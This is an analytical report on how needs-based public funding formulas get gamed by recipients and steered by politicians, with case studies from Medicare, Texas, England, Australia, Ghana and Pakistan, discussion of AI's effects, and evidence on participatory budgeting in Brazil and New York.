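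MedPAC lists several causes for that sum, including false diagnoses and more thorough records, and it is often impossible to separate them with the available data, so the sum does not measure fraud. The size of the gap is also in dispute. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, who put the gap at only 1.5% to 2%. Estimates can differ this much because nobody observes the score that a private plan's member would have had in traditional Medicare.

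### Disability labels in Texas

Texas gives school districts extra money for pupils in special education. In the 1990s, changes in state policy raised this amount more in some districts than in others. *The impact of fiscal incentives on student disability rates* (Cullen, 2003) used these differences to test whether districts labelled more pupils as disabled when each label brought in more money.

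School districts labelled more pupils as disabled when the label brought in more money. The University of Michigan's *Many schools designate students as disabled to garner aid* describes Cullen's study of more than 1,000 districts over six years. When the extra revenue for a special education pupil rose by 10%, the share of pupils with a disability label rose by 1.4%, which would take a district from 10% to 10.14%. The extra revenue was growing by about 9% a year, enough to raise the share by about 1.3% annually. The share actually grew by 3.6% a year, so money accounted for over a third of the growth. Cullen's published estimate is nearly 40%.

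The study shows that money affected labelling, but it doesn't show that the extra labels were wrong. Assessments and special teaching cost money, and a district might have known for years that some pupils needed help it could not afford.

Texas later capped the number of pupils in special education. The American Economic Association's *Getting the help they need* (2021) describes research by Briana Ballis and Katelyn Heath, who found that losing a place under the cap led pupils to complete less education. Many of these pupils had probably needed the help, so a cap can stop districts from adding accurate labels as well as doubtful ones.

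### Neglect of what the formula does not count

Neglect is the hardest kind of gaming to study, because there tend to be few records of whatever a formula leaves out. In Medicare Advantage, insurers report diagnoses thoroughly, but MedPAC finds their data on the care that members receive incomplete. Insurers also spent about $24 billion in 2023 on services that traditional Medicare does not cover, such as dental care, and the government has little information on how much members used them. These gaps do not show that insurers neglect their patients, but they mean an insurer could put more effort into recording illness than into treating it without the government noticing.

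### Who pays for gaming?

When the total budget is fixed, any money a recipient gains by gaming the formula comes from other recipients. Suppose ten districts share €30m, and each has 1,000 pupils with a disability label, so each label is worth €3,000. One district then adds 200 false labels. There are now 10,200 labels worth €2,941 each. The dishonest district gains about €529,000, and each of the other nine loses about €59,000.

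If the others notice, they have a reason to copy it. Once nine districts have added 200 false labels each, a label is worth only €2,542, and the one honest district has lost €458,000, or 15% of its money. If it also adds 200, every district is back to €3m. No district has gained, but any that stops cheating will lose money. The records have also become useless for comparing need.

Medicare Advantage has no fixed total, so taxpayers and patients pay instead. MedPAC estimates that the higher payments to private plans will add $11 billion to Medicare premiums in 2026. Only part of those higher payments comes from diagnoses. People in traditional Medicare pay the higher premiums too.

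#### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a false label brings in €3,000 and auditors detect 5% of false labels. A recipient who cares only about money will cheat unless the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

0.05 × penalty > €3,000, so the penalty must exceed €60,000.

This penalty includes returning the money. If recipients only have to repay the €3,000, a false label costs them €150 on average and still gains them €2,850. Raising the detection rate to 20% would lower the necessary penalty to €15,000. Auditors can often achieve that rate without more staff by checking unusual patterns first, such as 45,000 people with the same score.

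Large penalties work badly when a label is a matter of judgement. Suppose auditors check 5% of labels and wrongly reject one in ten honest ones. With a penalty of €60,000, each honest label has an expected cost of €300. An honest school spends its €3,000 on the pupil, so it loses money on average by applying the label, and it may leave borderline pupils without help. Many people and institutions also have reasons other than money to be honest, so a smaller penalty might deter most of them from cheating.

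### What does AI change?

A prediction model can learn from records that recipients have already gamed. Suppose 1,000 people have an illness that costs €4,000 a year to treat, and insurers add the same diagnosis to the records of 1,000 healthy members. A model trained on these records will estimate that the diagnosis adds €2,000 to a person's costs. If the government pays that amount, insurers that invented diagnoses still profit from their healthy members, while an honest insurer receives half the cost of treating the illness. The model may still predict average costs well, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

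Regularly retraining a model may not stop people from gaming it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a model that scores people on three behaviours and gives by far the most weight to the one that is easiest to fake. People fake it, so retraining reduces its weight to almost zero. They then have no reason to fake it, so it becomes a good predictor again, and the next retraining restores the original weight. The cycle repeats without settling. The first model had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data but about 4,200 once people responded to it. The case is deliberately extreme to make the danger clear, and in other cases retraining can settle on stable weights.

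AI can also make it cheaper for recipients to find labels that raise their funding. Suppose one patient record in 100 contains grounds for an extra diagnosis worth €3,000. Searching a record is worth €30 on average, so a hospital would not pay a clerk €50 to read each one, but it would pay €1 for software to do so. Some of the diagnoses will be real ones that doctors forgot to record, and adding those makes the data more accurate. But until every hospital has such software, money will move towards the hospitals that have it, much as it moved between English regions when some hospitals recorded more diagnoses than others.

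### Can a model allow for gaming in advance?

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. They treat it as a game in which a government first commits to a rule, and each recipient then decides how much to change its data. The government tries to choose the rule that will work best after recipients have responded, even if another rule would fit the original data better.

In a simple model, the overpayment from faking a measure grows with the square of the measure's weight. Suppose a formula pays *b* euros for each unit of the measure, and faking *d* units costs the recipient ½*cd*², where a higher *c* means the measure is harder to fake. The recipient's profit is *bd* − ½*cd*², which is largest when *d* = *b*/*c*. The overpayment is then *b* × *d*, or *b*²/*c*.

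If the weight *b* is €10 and *c* is 5, a recipient fakes two units and receives €20 too much. If the government halves the weight to €5, the recipient fakes one unit and receives €5 too much, which is three-quarters less.

Subtracting €20 from every payment would make the shares right again if everyone could fake the measure equally easily, but some recipients are better at it. At the original weight, a recipient with a *c* of 1 would fake ten units and receive €100 too much. Subtracting the same amount from everyone would leave that recipient overpaid and underpay those who had faked nothing. Medicare's 5.9% cut has this flaw. According to MedPAC, 16% of private plans' members in 2024 were in plans that recorded fewer extra diagnoses than the cut assumed. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's.

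#### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a model designed to resist gaming on 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as making more calls, which showed how easily people could change it. The researchers then built two models to predict characteristics such as income. The standard model used the behaviours that predicted best in ordinary phone use, while the robust model gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to change.

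In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, or roughly $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some were told nothing about how it would guess, while others saw the formula in plain words and could use sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn them. Disclosing the formula made the standard model perform 23% worse and the robust model 9.3% worse, though the true loss for the robust model could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

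In the online appendix to their study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report that the same reward per action would produce about 14 times as many extra texts as extra outgoing calls. They also test a cheaper method, in which researchers ask people how they would respond to a reward instead of paying them to find out. For a disclosed rule that predicts income, the expected error was $3.88 with the standard model, $3.64 with the survey method and $3.59 with the full experiment. For a rule that predicts intelligence, the three methods performed almost equally.

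These results show that a formula can work reasonably well without being secret. But the participants were individuals playing for small sums over a few months, while a hospital group has specialist staff and far more to gain. A health ministry could hardly measure how easily hospitals invent diagnoses by paying them to practise it.

#### Rewarding real effort

Not every response to a rule is harmful. *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* models people who can raise their scores by gaming the rule or by making a real effort, as a student might cheat or study. It finds that if any reasonable rule can encourage real effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

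Needs formulas make this harder because recipients usually get more money by appearing worse off. A student who studies gets a better mark, but a school in Nevada may lose money when its pupils improve. A formula can still reward some useful effort, such as finding people with undiagnosed illnesses. The government would then have to check that these patients were ill and had received treatment.

### Comparing the defences

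The most direct defence is to use inputs that recipients cannot change, such as age or the results of another body's survey. Colombia's household surveys stayed free of the distortion in the official scores because the answers did not affect anyone's benefits. But such inputs may miss much of the need. If Medicare paid by age alone, insurers would profit by attracting healthy 80-year-olds and avoiding sick ones. Michael Geruso told UT News that adjusting payments for illness solves this problem. He advised keeping the adjustment but giving less weight to the conditions that insurers can most easily manipulate.

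Medicare has since tried something similar, phasing in a new risk model between 2024 and 2026 that was designed partly to reduce the effect of differences in recording. MedPAC estimates that this narrowed the gap in risk scores by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the change. This is good evidence that changing the weights can help, though it did not remove the gap. Lower weights disadvantage patients whose conditions are real but easily exaggerated, because insurers receive less for treating them.

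A government also has to keep the lower weight once it starts to work. Frankel and Kartik point out in *Improving Information* that when a rule relies less on data that people can manipulate, the data become more trustworthy, which tempts the designer to rely on them more. If officials raise the weight again, the gaming returns, and a model that retrains automatically would raise it every time the data became more trustworthy.

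Lagged data make gaming less attractive by delaying the reward. England's hospital weights for 2026/27 came from costs in 2018/19, so a hospital could not raise them by changing what it recorded this year. A government could wait three years before counting a new label, and the official who invented it might have moved on by then. But an area whose need suddenly rises would also wait three years for help. Lags work best for needs that change slowly, such as long-term illness, and badly for needs that follow a factory closure or an influx of refugees.

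Audits avoid these losses of accuracy because they don't change the formula. They work well against invented people and identical interviews, which an auditor can disprove. They are less effective against relabelling, because a second doctor might reasonably agree with the first. Lower weights are probably the better defence against relabelling.

### Does secrecy prevent gaming?

The best argument for secrecy comes from Colombia, where the jump at 47 appeared soon after officials received the formula. When the government began a second census of the poor in 2003, it wrote a new formula and kept it secret. In Kenya, secrecy protected the standard model from a 23% loss of performance.

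But the Colombian officials also ran the interviews and processed the answers, so they could use what they knew about the formula. Families had learned that they needed a low score, not just an interview, which gave politicians another reason to change the answers. Secrecy did not end the problem. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating the second census.

People can also work out a secret rule by watching its results. According to a press report cited by Björkegren and colleagues, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study how a digital lender approved loans, and after several months took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Participants in the Kenyan experiment had much less chance to learn, because nobody faced a secret rule for a characteristic after seeing the formula for it. The experiment may therefore overstate how well secrecy would work in a programme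 that runs for years.

Large recipients have the best chance of working out a secret formula. An insurer with a million members can compare its members' records with the payments it receives for them, and AI makes this analysis cheaper. A single family or a small rural school has too few cases to learn from. Secrecy can therefore hide the formula from everyone except the recipients most able to game it.

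Secret weights hurt honest recipients most when there is a mistake. Suppose an interviewer records the wrong level of schooling for a Colombian family, which then scores 48, too high to get the insurance. If the weights are public, the family can see that correcting the answer would bring its score below the cut-off. If they are secret, the family may not know which answer to check or whether an appeal is worth making. When weights are secret, as in Nevada, mistakes in the formula itself are even harder to find.

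A government can avoid most of this conflict by publishing the formula and keeping its audit plans secret. Honest recipients need to know how their data affect their funding, but not which records an auditor will check next. Publishing the weights will still lead to some gaming, which the government can reduce by choosing weights that account for gaming and by having someone other than the recipient collect the data. Secret weights are easier to defend for a short emergency programme, because people have little time to work out the rule. Even then, applicants should be able to see and correct the facts in their own records.

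## Do formulas stop politicians from steering money?

The politicians in charge of a needs-based budget can distort it too. Political capture means steering money, or shaping the rule that divides it, to serve the electoral or private interests of those in power. For example, a minister might send grants to closely contested seats before an election. Governments often adopt formulas to prevent this, because a minister who has to follow a published rule can't choose who gets the money, though someone still has to choose the rule.

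### How ministers chose 101 English towns

In July 2019, the British government announced a £3.6 billion Towns Fund for struggling English towns. It invited 101 of them to bid for up to £25 million each, or £50 million in exceptional cases. The National Audit Office's *Review of the Town Deals selection process* (2020), written by the body that audits public spending for Parliament, describes how the government chose them:

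1. Officials listed England's 1,082 towns and removed the half with less income deprivation, which left 541.
2. They scored each town out of 10. Income deprivation counted for three points and fit with other government programmes for two. Skills, productivity, exposure to Brexit, recent economic shocks and investment opportunities counted for one each.
3. They recommended a number of towns for each region and sorted the towns into three priority groups, mostly by their scores within the region.
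4. Ministers made the final choice. Officials advised them to take every high-priority town, choose up to 60 others and record their reasons.

| Priority group | Towns in group | Towns selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Medium | 318 | 49 | 15% |
| Low | 183 | 12 | 7% |

In the lower two groups, ministers chose some towns over others with higher scores. They chose Cheadle, for example, over hundreds of higher-scoring towns, though it had the seventh-lowest score of all 541. The National Audit Office described these choices without judging them.

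In *The Pork Barrel Politics of the Towns Fund*, the political scientist Chris Hanretty tested whether party politics explained which towns were selected. Hanretty reports that being in a seat the governing Conservatives held by a very narrow margin raised a town's chance of selection by 45 percentage points relative to the comparison group, with a plausible range of 31 to 58 points.

Ministers might have had honest reasons to weigh the criteria differently from their officials. For instance, they might have cared more about investment opportunities than about skills, and Conservative towns might have happened to offer more such opportunities. To check this, Hanretty ran 127 statistical models, one for every possible combination of the seven criteria. Towns in Conservative seats had an advantage in all of them. An unmeasured factor could still explain this advantage, but Hanretty estimates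 that it would have to be linked to selection 30 times as strongly as the officials' ranking was.

The choices may not have won the Conservatives any votes. In seats with a selected town, their share of the vote at the 2019 election was 0.22 percentage points higher than otherwise expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ministers may still have been trying to win votes, since they chose the towns before they could know the result.

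#### The government's defence

The Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, concluded in *Selecting towns for the Towns Fund* (2020) that the selection was "not impartial" and that ministers' reasons were vague. The ministry replied that an open competition would have favoured towns with experience of writing bids, and that ministers had wanted a geographical spread and had chosen only from the more deprived half of the country.

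The UK government's *Towns Fund Selection Process* (2021), a summary of the advice to the ministry's top civil servant, reports that officials themselves recommended leaving room for judgement, because there were arguments for and against most towns and because political accountability mattered. The advice added that when ministers departed from the recommended regional numbers, the average score changed little and more money went to needier regions.

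That last point does not answer Hanretty's finding. If a minister replaces a town in a safe seat with an equally deprived one in a marginal seat, the average score stays the same, and so does the regional total if both towns are in the same region. The argument from accountability is better, but voters can't hold ministers to account for reasons they have not seen. At first, the ministry published only the list of winners. In its formal reply to the committee, the UK government refused to release the full advice. It promised to give the committee the criteria and scores behind its later funding decisions, but only after it had made all of those decisions.

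### Sports clubs in marginal seats

Australia's case is better documented. In 2018 the government invited sports clubs and councils to apply for grants for facilities such as changing rooms and floodlights. A public agency, Sport Australia, scored the applications out of 100 against published criteria, and the sports minister, Bridget McKenzie, awarded A$100 million to 684 of them.

According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Award of Funding under the Community Sport Infrastructure Program* (2020), the minister's office ran its own assessment alongside the agency's. Its written approach was to focus on marginal seats held by the governing Coalition and on 17 seats the Coalition hoped to win from others. The office told the agency which projects the minister would approve, and in the first round the agency changed its recommendations to match. In the third round, the agency had not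 recommended 73% of the projects the minister approved.

If grants had gone to the applications the agency scored highest, every successful application would have scored at least 74, but 417 of the 684 scored less. One rejected application, which scored 98, asked for about A$45,000 to make the toilets at a skating venue accessible to disabled people.

The figure of 417 makes the political effect look larger than it was. The minister preferred small grants, so the money stretched to about 230 more projects than the agency's ranking would have funded, and some of the extra ones were bound to score below 74. The sums of money are a better guide:

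| Seats | Grants if awarded on merit | Grants awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, held by the Coalition | A$25.8m | A$28.0m |
| Targeted, held by others | A$9.2m | A$13.0m |
| Safe or fairly safe, held by the Coalition | A$40.1m | A$34.4m |

Safe government seats lost the most. The Coalition's seats as a whole received 60% of the grants, though the agency's assessors would have given them 66%. An investigator who compared only government and opposition seats would have concluded that the minister had favored the opposition.

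The prime minister asked Phil Gaetjens, the head of his department, to review the affair. The review found "no basis" for thinking politics was the minister's "primary determining factor" (The New Daily, 2022). The prime minister also cited the review's approval rates, which HR Career's *McKenzie quits over minor issue* reports as 32% for marginal or targeted seats and 36% elsewhere. McKenzie resigned from the cabinet in 2020 because she had not declared her membership of a shooting club that received A$36,000.

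Approval rates are weak evidence here because they count small and large grants equally. The audit's figures imply that the targeted seats won about 12% of the grants, roughly what they would have won on merit, but received about 13% of the money instead of about 9%. The approval rates also don't account for the office's written plan to focus on those seats.

### A formula that changed almost every year

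In 1994, Ghana began using a formula to divide the District Assemblies Common Fund among its districts. The fund became local government's largest source of finance, and the same formula applied to every district. If formulas prevent favouritism, districts with the same indicators should have received the same grant regardless of how they voted.

Banful (2011), in *Do formula-based intergovernmental transfer mechanisms eliminate politically motivated targeting?*, compared grants with election results from 1994 to 2005. Districts where the last presidential election had been close received more money per head. The government chose and amended the formula's indicators and weights in ways that favoured those districts, so it could target them without breaking the formula.

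According to a policy note on the same research from IFPRI, a food policy research institute, the fund's administrator proposed the formula and parliament voted on it. But the president appointed the administrator and could reward or punish members of parliament for their votes. The formula changed every year of the study except 1995, and the changes tended to help districts with narrow margins.

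A simplified example shows how little a government needs to change. Suppose a marginal district and a safe district, with equal populations, share £200 million under a formula that uses two indicators, shortage of doctors and shortage of schools. The marginal district scores 60 on doctors and 40 on schools, and the safe district scores 40 on doctors and 60 on schools.

| Weight on doctors | Weight on schools | Marginal district | Safe district |
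|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | £100m | £100m |
| 70% | 30% | £108m | £92m |
| 30% | 70% | £92m | £108m |

A government could defend any of these rows in good faith, but it could also choose the second row to win votes before an election and present it as a health policy.

Later studies differ on which Ghanaian districts benefited. *Rewarding Allegiance* (Brunnschweiler and Obeng, 2020) used data up to 2014 and found that districts received more if their member of parliament belonged to the ruling party, as the centrally appointed district head did. *Intergovernmental fiscal transfers and tactical political maneuverings* covered 167 districts over the same 20 years and found that grants rose by 8.4% in election years and that swing districts received 5.2% more than others. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a government may favour both loyal and undecided districts or change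 its strategy over time. Both studies found that the formula failed to remove politics from the grants.

Ghana's formula may still have reduced the steering of money by politicians. The IFPRI note cites earlier research showing that Ghana's central education spending per pupil in 1998 was 27% higher in districts that had voted overwhelmingly for the ruling party. In Kenya in the 1980s, the president's strongholds had a third of the population but received at least 57% of the road budget each year. An advantage of 5.2% looks modest next to these figures. The comparison is rough, since roads, schools and general grants differ, and no one knows how Ghana would have divided the fund without a formula.

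### Where rules did reduce favouritism

The clearest success comes from Pakistan. Its government used to let politicians choose which poor households received cash transfers. Haseeb and Vyborny (2016) estimated in *Imposing institutions* that households in a winning politician's village were three to five times as likely as others to receive help. Foreign donors then made their aid conditional on a new system, and the government built a national database of household assets to decide who was poor enough to qualify.

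*Data, discretion and institutional capacity* (Haseeb and Vyborny, 2020) found that both favouritism and payments to wealthy households fell after the reform. The paper estimated that the reform's benefits to welfare were seven times its costs, even though collecting the data was expensive.

India's central government sends money to the states through more than one channel, which allows a comparison within one country. Khemani found in *Partisan politics and intergovernmental transfers in India* that states run by the national ruling party usually received more when politicians decided the distribution, but states run by other parties received more when an independent agency with constitutional authority decided it. The agency's distribution might not be neutral either, but it is hard to see how the ruling party could have wanted it.

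In both cases, the people who stood to gain from favouritism did not control the rule. In Ghana, the president had influence over the person who proposed it, and could revise it almost every year. Replacing discretion with a formula therefore seems to help most when politicians cannot easily rewrite the formula to suit the next election. The Pakistani reform also had an easier task, since it selected households by their possessions. A formula for whole districts has to combine health, schooling, roads and much else, which leaves more room to argue about how much weight each should get.

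### Where can someone steer a formula?

Anyone who wants to move money without openly breaking a formula has at least six options:

- **Indicators.** A government that wants to help rural areas can count distance from a hospital. One that prefers cities can count homelessness.
- **Weights.** The same indicators can produce different winners, as in the example of doctors and schools.
- **Data years.** Older figures favour places that have since recovered, and newer ones favour places in recent decline. In the English council formula, the choice of spending years also determines how much deprivation seems to matter.
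- **Thresholds.** The Towns Fund excluded every town below the median for income deprivation. A slightly different cut-off would have let some towns in or kept others out, whatever their other problems.
- **Floors.** A guarantee against losses protects places that did well under the old system, and other places may have to pay for it.
- **Money outside the formula.** A government can divide its main grant scrupulously and hand out a smaller fund by choice. The Towns Fund was separate from the main grants to councils.

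The last option is the hardest to control by improving a formula, because the formula doesn't allocate this money. Competitive funds have another drawback besides favouritism. *Ill-gotten gains* (Clegg and Davies, 2024) notes the complaint that English councils spend a great deal of effort competing for such grants, then struggle to plan because the money is unpredictable and short-term.

### Who gained from England's new council formulas?

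The formulas England introduced for councils in 2026 moved money towards deprived areas that can raise little from council tax, the local tax on homes. The government estimates what each council needs to spend and subtracts what it could raise at a standard tax rate, so councils with expensive homes and little deprivation tend to lose funding.

The ministry kept that overall direction but changed several details between mid-2025 and the final version in February 2026. Two of these changes show how a technical correction can affect who benefits.

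One change was the switch to a deprivation index that measures income after housing costs. A family with an average wage and a very high rent may now count as deprived, which helps areas such as London. For district services alone, each point on the index adds £1.52 per resident to estimated annual need, so a five-point rise in a borough of 300,000 people would add about £2.3 million a year.

The other change was to stop counting commuters and visitors as if they were residents. In a district of 150,000 people, the final formula adds about £47 for each extra daytime visitor, compared with at least £114 for each resident. Centres with large daytime populations lose funding as a result, and quieter places gain.

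There were good reasons for both changes. Rent affects how much a family has to live on, and a commuter doesn't usually need a bin collection. But the governing Labour Party held most of London's seats, so a suspicious opponent could call the new index a favour to its voters. A gain for a party's supporters doesn't prove this, because almost any change to a national formula will help some seats that the government holds.

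#### What a floor costs

The government is phasing in the new shares over three years, with floors to limit what some councils can lose. A floor gives a council time to adjust, for example by cancelling contracts or closing buildings. But when the total is fixed, the money for the floor has to come from other councils.

Suppose three councils, A, B and C, share £300 million, and a new formula moves £30 million from A to C. The government then promises that no council will lose more than 5% of its old grant.

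| Council | Old grant | New formula | New formula with 5% limit on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £120m | £90m | £114m |
| B | £100m | £100m | £95m |
| C | £80m | £110m | £91m |

Council A now loses only £6 million. C gains £11 million of the £30 million it is due under the formula. B, whose old grant already matched its formula amount, loses £5 million to help pay for A's protection. A government could avoid this by adding £24 million, enough to give A its floor and the others their full formula amounts. If it promised that no council would lose anything and added no money, all the old grants would stay in place.

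A floor also preserves any favouritism in the old grants. If an earlier government had overfunded A to win votes there, the floor would keep A overfunded. A floor that shrinks each year until it disappears does less damage than a permanent one, provided the next government does not extend it.

### Political judgement without capture

Politicians have to make some of these choices, because statistics can't be used to determine whether a coastal town with few jobs deserves more than an inland town with poor housing. A minister who announces that coastal towns will get priority, and applies this to all of them, is making a political judgement that voters can see and may disagree with. If the minister chooses only the coastal towns in marginal seats, the official reason no longer explains the result.

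In Australia the motives were written down, but that is rare, so investigators usually have to infer them from how the choice was made. Useful evidence includes whether ministers settled the criterion before they saw which places would win, and whether they applied it to every place that met it. Ministers did badly by this standard when they chose places for the Towns Fund. They gave reasons, such as poor transport links, that officials had not used in the scoring, and did not give them for every town with the same problem.

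The officials' own regional quotas also changed the result. Hanretty calculated that the North West would have had 32 of the towns if the scores alone had decided, whereas the officials recommended 21. The quotas moved more places between regions than many ministerial preferences could, but they followed a needs-based rule that applied to every region. They were still a judgement that the public should have been able to examine at the time.

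Disclosure does not always prevent unfairness. A government can openly pursue an unfair policy, and a majority of voters may like it because they benefit. Opponents can argue against a published rule, but they may still lose. Secrecy is also not always a sign of capture. The ministry said it withheld its reasons partly to stop towns from gaming a later competition by changing their behaviour. The committee was not convinced, because the ministry had not yet decided how that competition would work.

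### Does AI leave politicians less room?

AI could reduce favouritism in the way Pakistan's database did, by applying the same test to every household or town, whether or not it is in a marginal seat. It can also process far more cases than a minister's office can. Australia's minister chose among about 2,000 applications without access to the full forms for the first two rounds, though a model could have processed every form.

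But people would still decide what to do with its output. IGC, a research centre that studies economic growth, describes how Pakistan's customs service uses software to flag suspicious shipments, while officers decide which ones to inspect. It concludes that digitisation "relocates rather than eliminates discretion". An experienced officer may notice something the software missed, and a corrupt one may let a shipment through. Similarly, the Towns Fund had a numerical score for every town, but ministers still chose Cheadle.

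AI also makes it easier to steer money through the choice of formula. Suppose a ministry can use any combination of ten plausible indicators, with three possible sets of data years and two possible thresholds. That makes 1,023 × 3 × 2, or 6,138, different formulas. An AI agent could calculate the grants under each one, list those that favour marginal seats, and draft a technical case for whichever the minister prefers. Every indicator in the chosen formula could be reasonable, and the only impropriety would be that the ministry searched for a formula that favoured those seats.

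Analysts with ordinary software could already search for a formula that favors the government's seats, but they might refuse or tell someone. In Australia, auditors pieced together what had happened from emails and sworn testimony by the minister's staff. If one adviser can do the work with an AI agent, there are fewer witnesses, although the agent's records could serve as evidence if the law required the ministry to keep them. When a formula is published, outsiders can run the same search and check whether the government picked one that was unusually good for its own seats.

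#### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency that funds research, museums and films, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending, had used ChatGPT, without a formula, to help review the grants.

The staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of projects and asked whether each one related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It had to start with yes or no and explain why in fewer than 120 characters. In the instruction, the staff did not define DEI or ask whether the project was any good or how much harm cancelling it would do. One of the cancelled grants was for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis had used as slave labour.

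ChatGPT had no power to cancel grants. The cancellation letters carried the name of the agency's acting chair, but DOGE staff played a large part in choosing which grants to cancel, and who had really made the decisions became an issue in court. In July 2025, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, issued a preliminary ruling in a case brought by writers. She found that the cancellations had probably violated the writers' right to free speech, because the government was hostile to the views it associated with the grants.

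The administration had said openly that it wanted to end spending on DEI, whereas the favouritism in Australia was hidden. But announcing a political aim does not make every way of pursuing it lawful, and grant holders could not tell from the stated aim how officials would apply it. The prompt produced no score that a museum could dispute, and slightly different wording might have produced a different list.

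## Does participatory budgeting reach those in greatest need?

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and decide, by vote or in an assembly, how to spend part of a public budget. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began doing this in 1989. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2019 there were thousands of such schemes, more than half of them in Europe.

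The best evidence that participatory budgeting helps poor people comes from Brazil, where many cities combined residents' choices with extra weight for poor neighbourhoods. The evidence is weaker where votes alone decide, partly because people who don't take part have no influence on the result.

### From a neighbourhood meeting to a new sewer

Brazilian cities have run the process in different ways, but Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, describes a typical yearly cycle based on Porto Alegre's:

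1. Each part of the city holds assemblies that are open to all its residents. They hear what happened to last year's projects, discuss what the area lacks, list the investments they want and elect delegates.
2. Delegates from the whole city meet to combine these lists into a draft of each area's priorities.
3. A participatory council, which includes representatives elected by residents, sets the criteria for ranking requests. It then works out an investment plan with the mayor's team.
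4. The city's legislature votes on the budget.
5. Delegates and council members follow the building work and report faults or delays to the mayor.

Salaries and debt payments take up much of a Brazilian city's budget, so residents mostly decide on new projects, such as clinics, schools and paved streets.

Along with residents' requests, the council considered how many people a project would serve, how poor the area was and how badly it lacked the thing requested. As an invented example, suppose a city scores each district from 1 to 4 on three measures: how highly residents ranked paving, how poor they are and how many of their streets are unpaved. A rich district with few unpaved streets that ranks paving first scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. A poor district with many that ranks it second scores 3 + 4 + 4 = 11. If the city divides its paving money between the two in proportion to their scores, the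 poor district gets 65% of it, even though its residents gave paving a lower priority.

Touchton and Wampler (2014) report in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* that many other Brazilian cities used a "quality of life index" to give poorer neighbourhoods more money per head. They cite earlier research that found the programmes in Porto Alegre and Belo Horizonte both spent more in poor communities than in richer ones.

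The resulting budget was not legally binding, so a mayor could still leave a promised sewer unbuilt. But residents knew what the city had promised, which made a broken promise easier to spot.

### Did Brazilian cities become healthier?

Residents at Porto Alegre's assemblies repeatedly ranked sanitation, paving and housing highest. In the early 1990s, public sewers reached fewer than 20% of Brazilian households, and waterborne diseases killed many infants. If participatory budgeting made cities follow residents' priorities, those cities should have spent more on sanitation and had fewer infant deaths.

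Gonçalves tested this on 3,650 areas, most of them single municipalities, using data from 1990 to 2004. The study compared changes in places that adopted participatory budgeting with changes elsewhere, controlling for the mayor's party, the size of the budget and trends in each state. The places that adopted it were richer, more urban and better educated than the rest, so Gonçalves repeated the comparison with two narrower groups.

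| Places compared | Change in budget share for health and sanitation | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 infants |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,650 areas | +3.3 percentage points | −2 |
| Adopters and non-adopters with similar incomes | +2.0 percentage points | −1 |
| Adopters only, before and after adoption | +1.2 percentage points | −1 |

The estimates are smaller when the comparison is fairer, but they are in the same direction. One death per 1,000 was about 5% of the 1990 rate. The two smaller falls in deaths are significant only at the lenient 10% level.

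Total spending per resident did not change noticeably, so the extra money for health and sanitation came from other services, mainly housing and urban works. Some of this extra money may have paid for roads, because cities often pave a street when they lay a sewer and usually record the paving as health and sanitation.

The shift in spending probably explains only part of the fall in deaths. By Gonçalves' estimates, moving an extra 3.3% of the budget to health and sanitation in a place with participatory budgeting would be associated with about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000, rather than two. Gonçalves suggests that residents' monitoring made the spending more effective. The mayors who adopted the process may also have done other things that saved lives, such as managing clinics better.

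Touchton and Wampler studied the 253 Brazilian cities with at least 100,000 people, from 1989 to 2008. They matched cities that used participatory budgeting with others of similar size, wealth, politics and location. Adoption was associated with 6% more spending on health and sanitation and 11% lower infant mortality. Cities that had used it for at least eight years had 19% lower infant mortality than those that had used it for less than four.

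Mayors chose whether to adopt the process, and neither study can fully correct for this. Researchers can match cities by income and party, but not easily by how much their mayors care about the poor. Cities may also have kept the programmes that were working and dropped the others, which would bias the result for long-running programmes. Still, the two studies found effects of similar size using different samples and methods, and the effects involved the services that residents had asked for. It is more likely than not that the process saved some lives.

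A programme's design also seems to matter. Wampler and Touchton (2019), in *Designing Institutions to Improve Well-Being*, compared 114 Brazilian programmes from 2009 to 2016. Infant mortality was lower where the programmes broadened participation, gave residents more to deliberate about and were part of the city's ordinary policymaking.

### Why New York moved less money to the poor

New York adopted the voting but not the extra weight for poor areas. Each member of its city council gets $5 million a year for capital projects, according to Local Progress, a network of local officials. In the most recent cycle it describes, 33 of the 51 members took part in participatory budgeting, and each typically let residents decide how to spend about $1 million. Every district gets the same allocation, so residents can move money between neighbourhoods within their district but not from a rich district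 to a poor one.

*Does Participatory Budgeting Change the Share of Public Funding* (Shybalkina and Bifulco, 2019) compared districts that adopted participatory budgeting early with districts that adopted it later. Within their districts, early adopters increased funding more in neighbourhoods with the next-to-lowest incomes, but they did not redirect money to those with the lowest.

One possible reason is that the poorest residents need things this money can't buy. PublicCEO, a news site for local government, notes that New York's process pays for construction but not for staff to run programmes. A family that needs childcare gets little from a renovated library. The poorest neighbourhoods may also have fewer tenants' groups or parents' associations to prepare proposals and gather votes.

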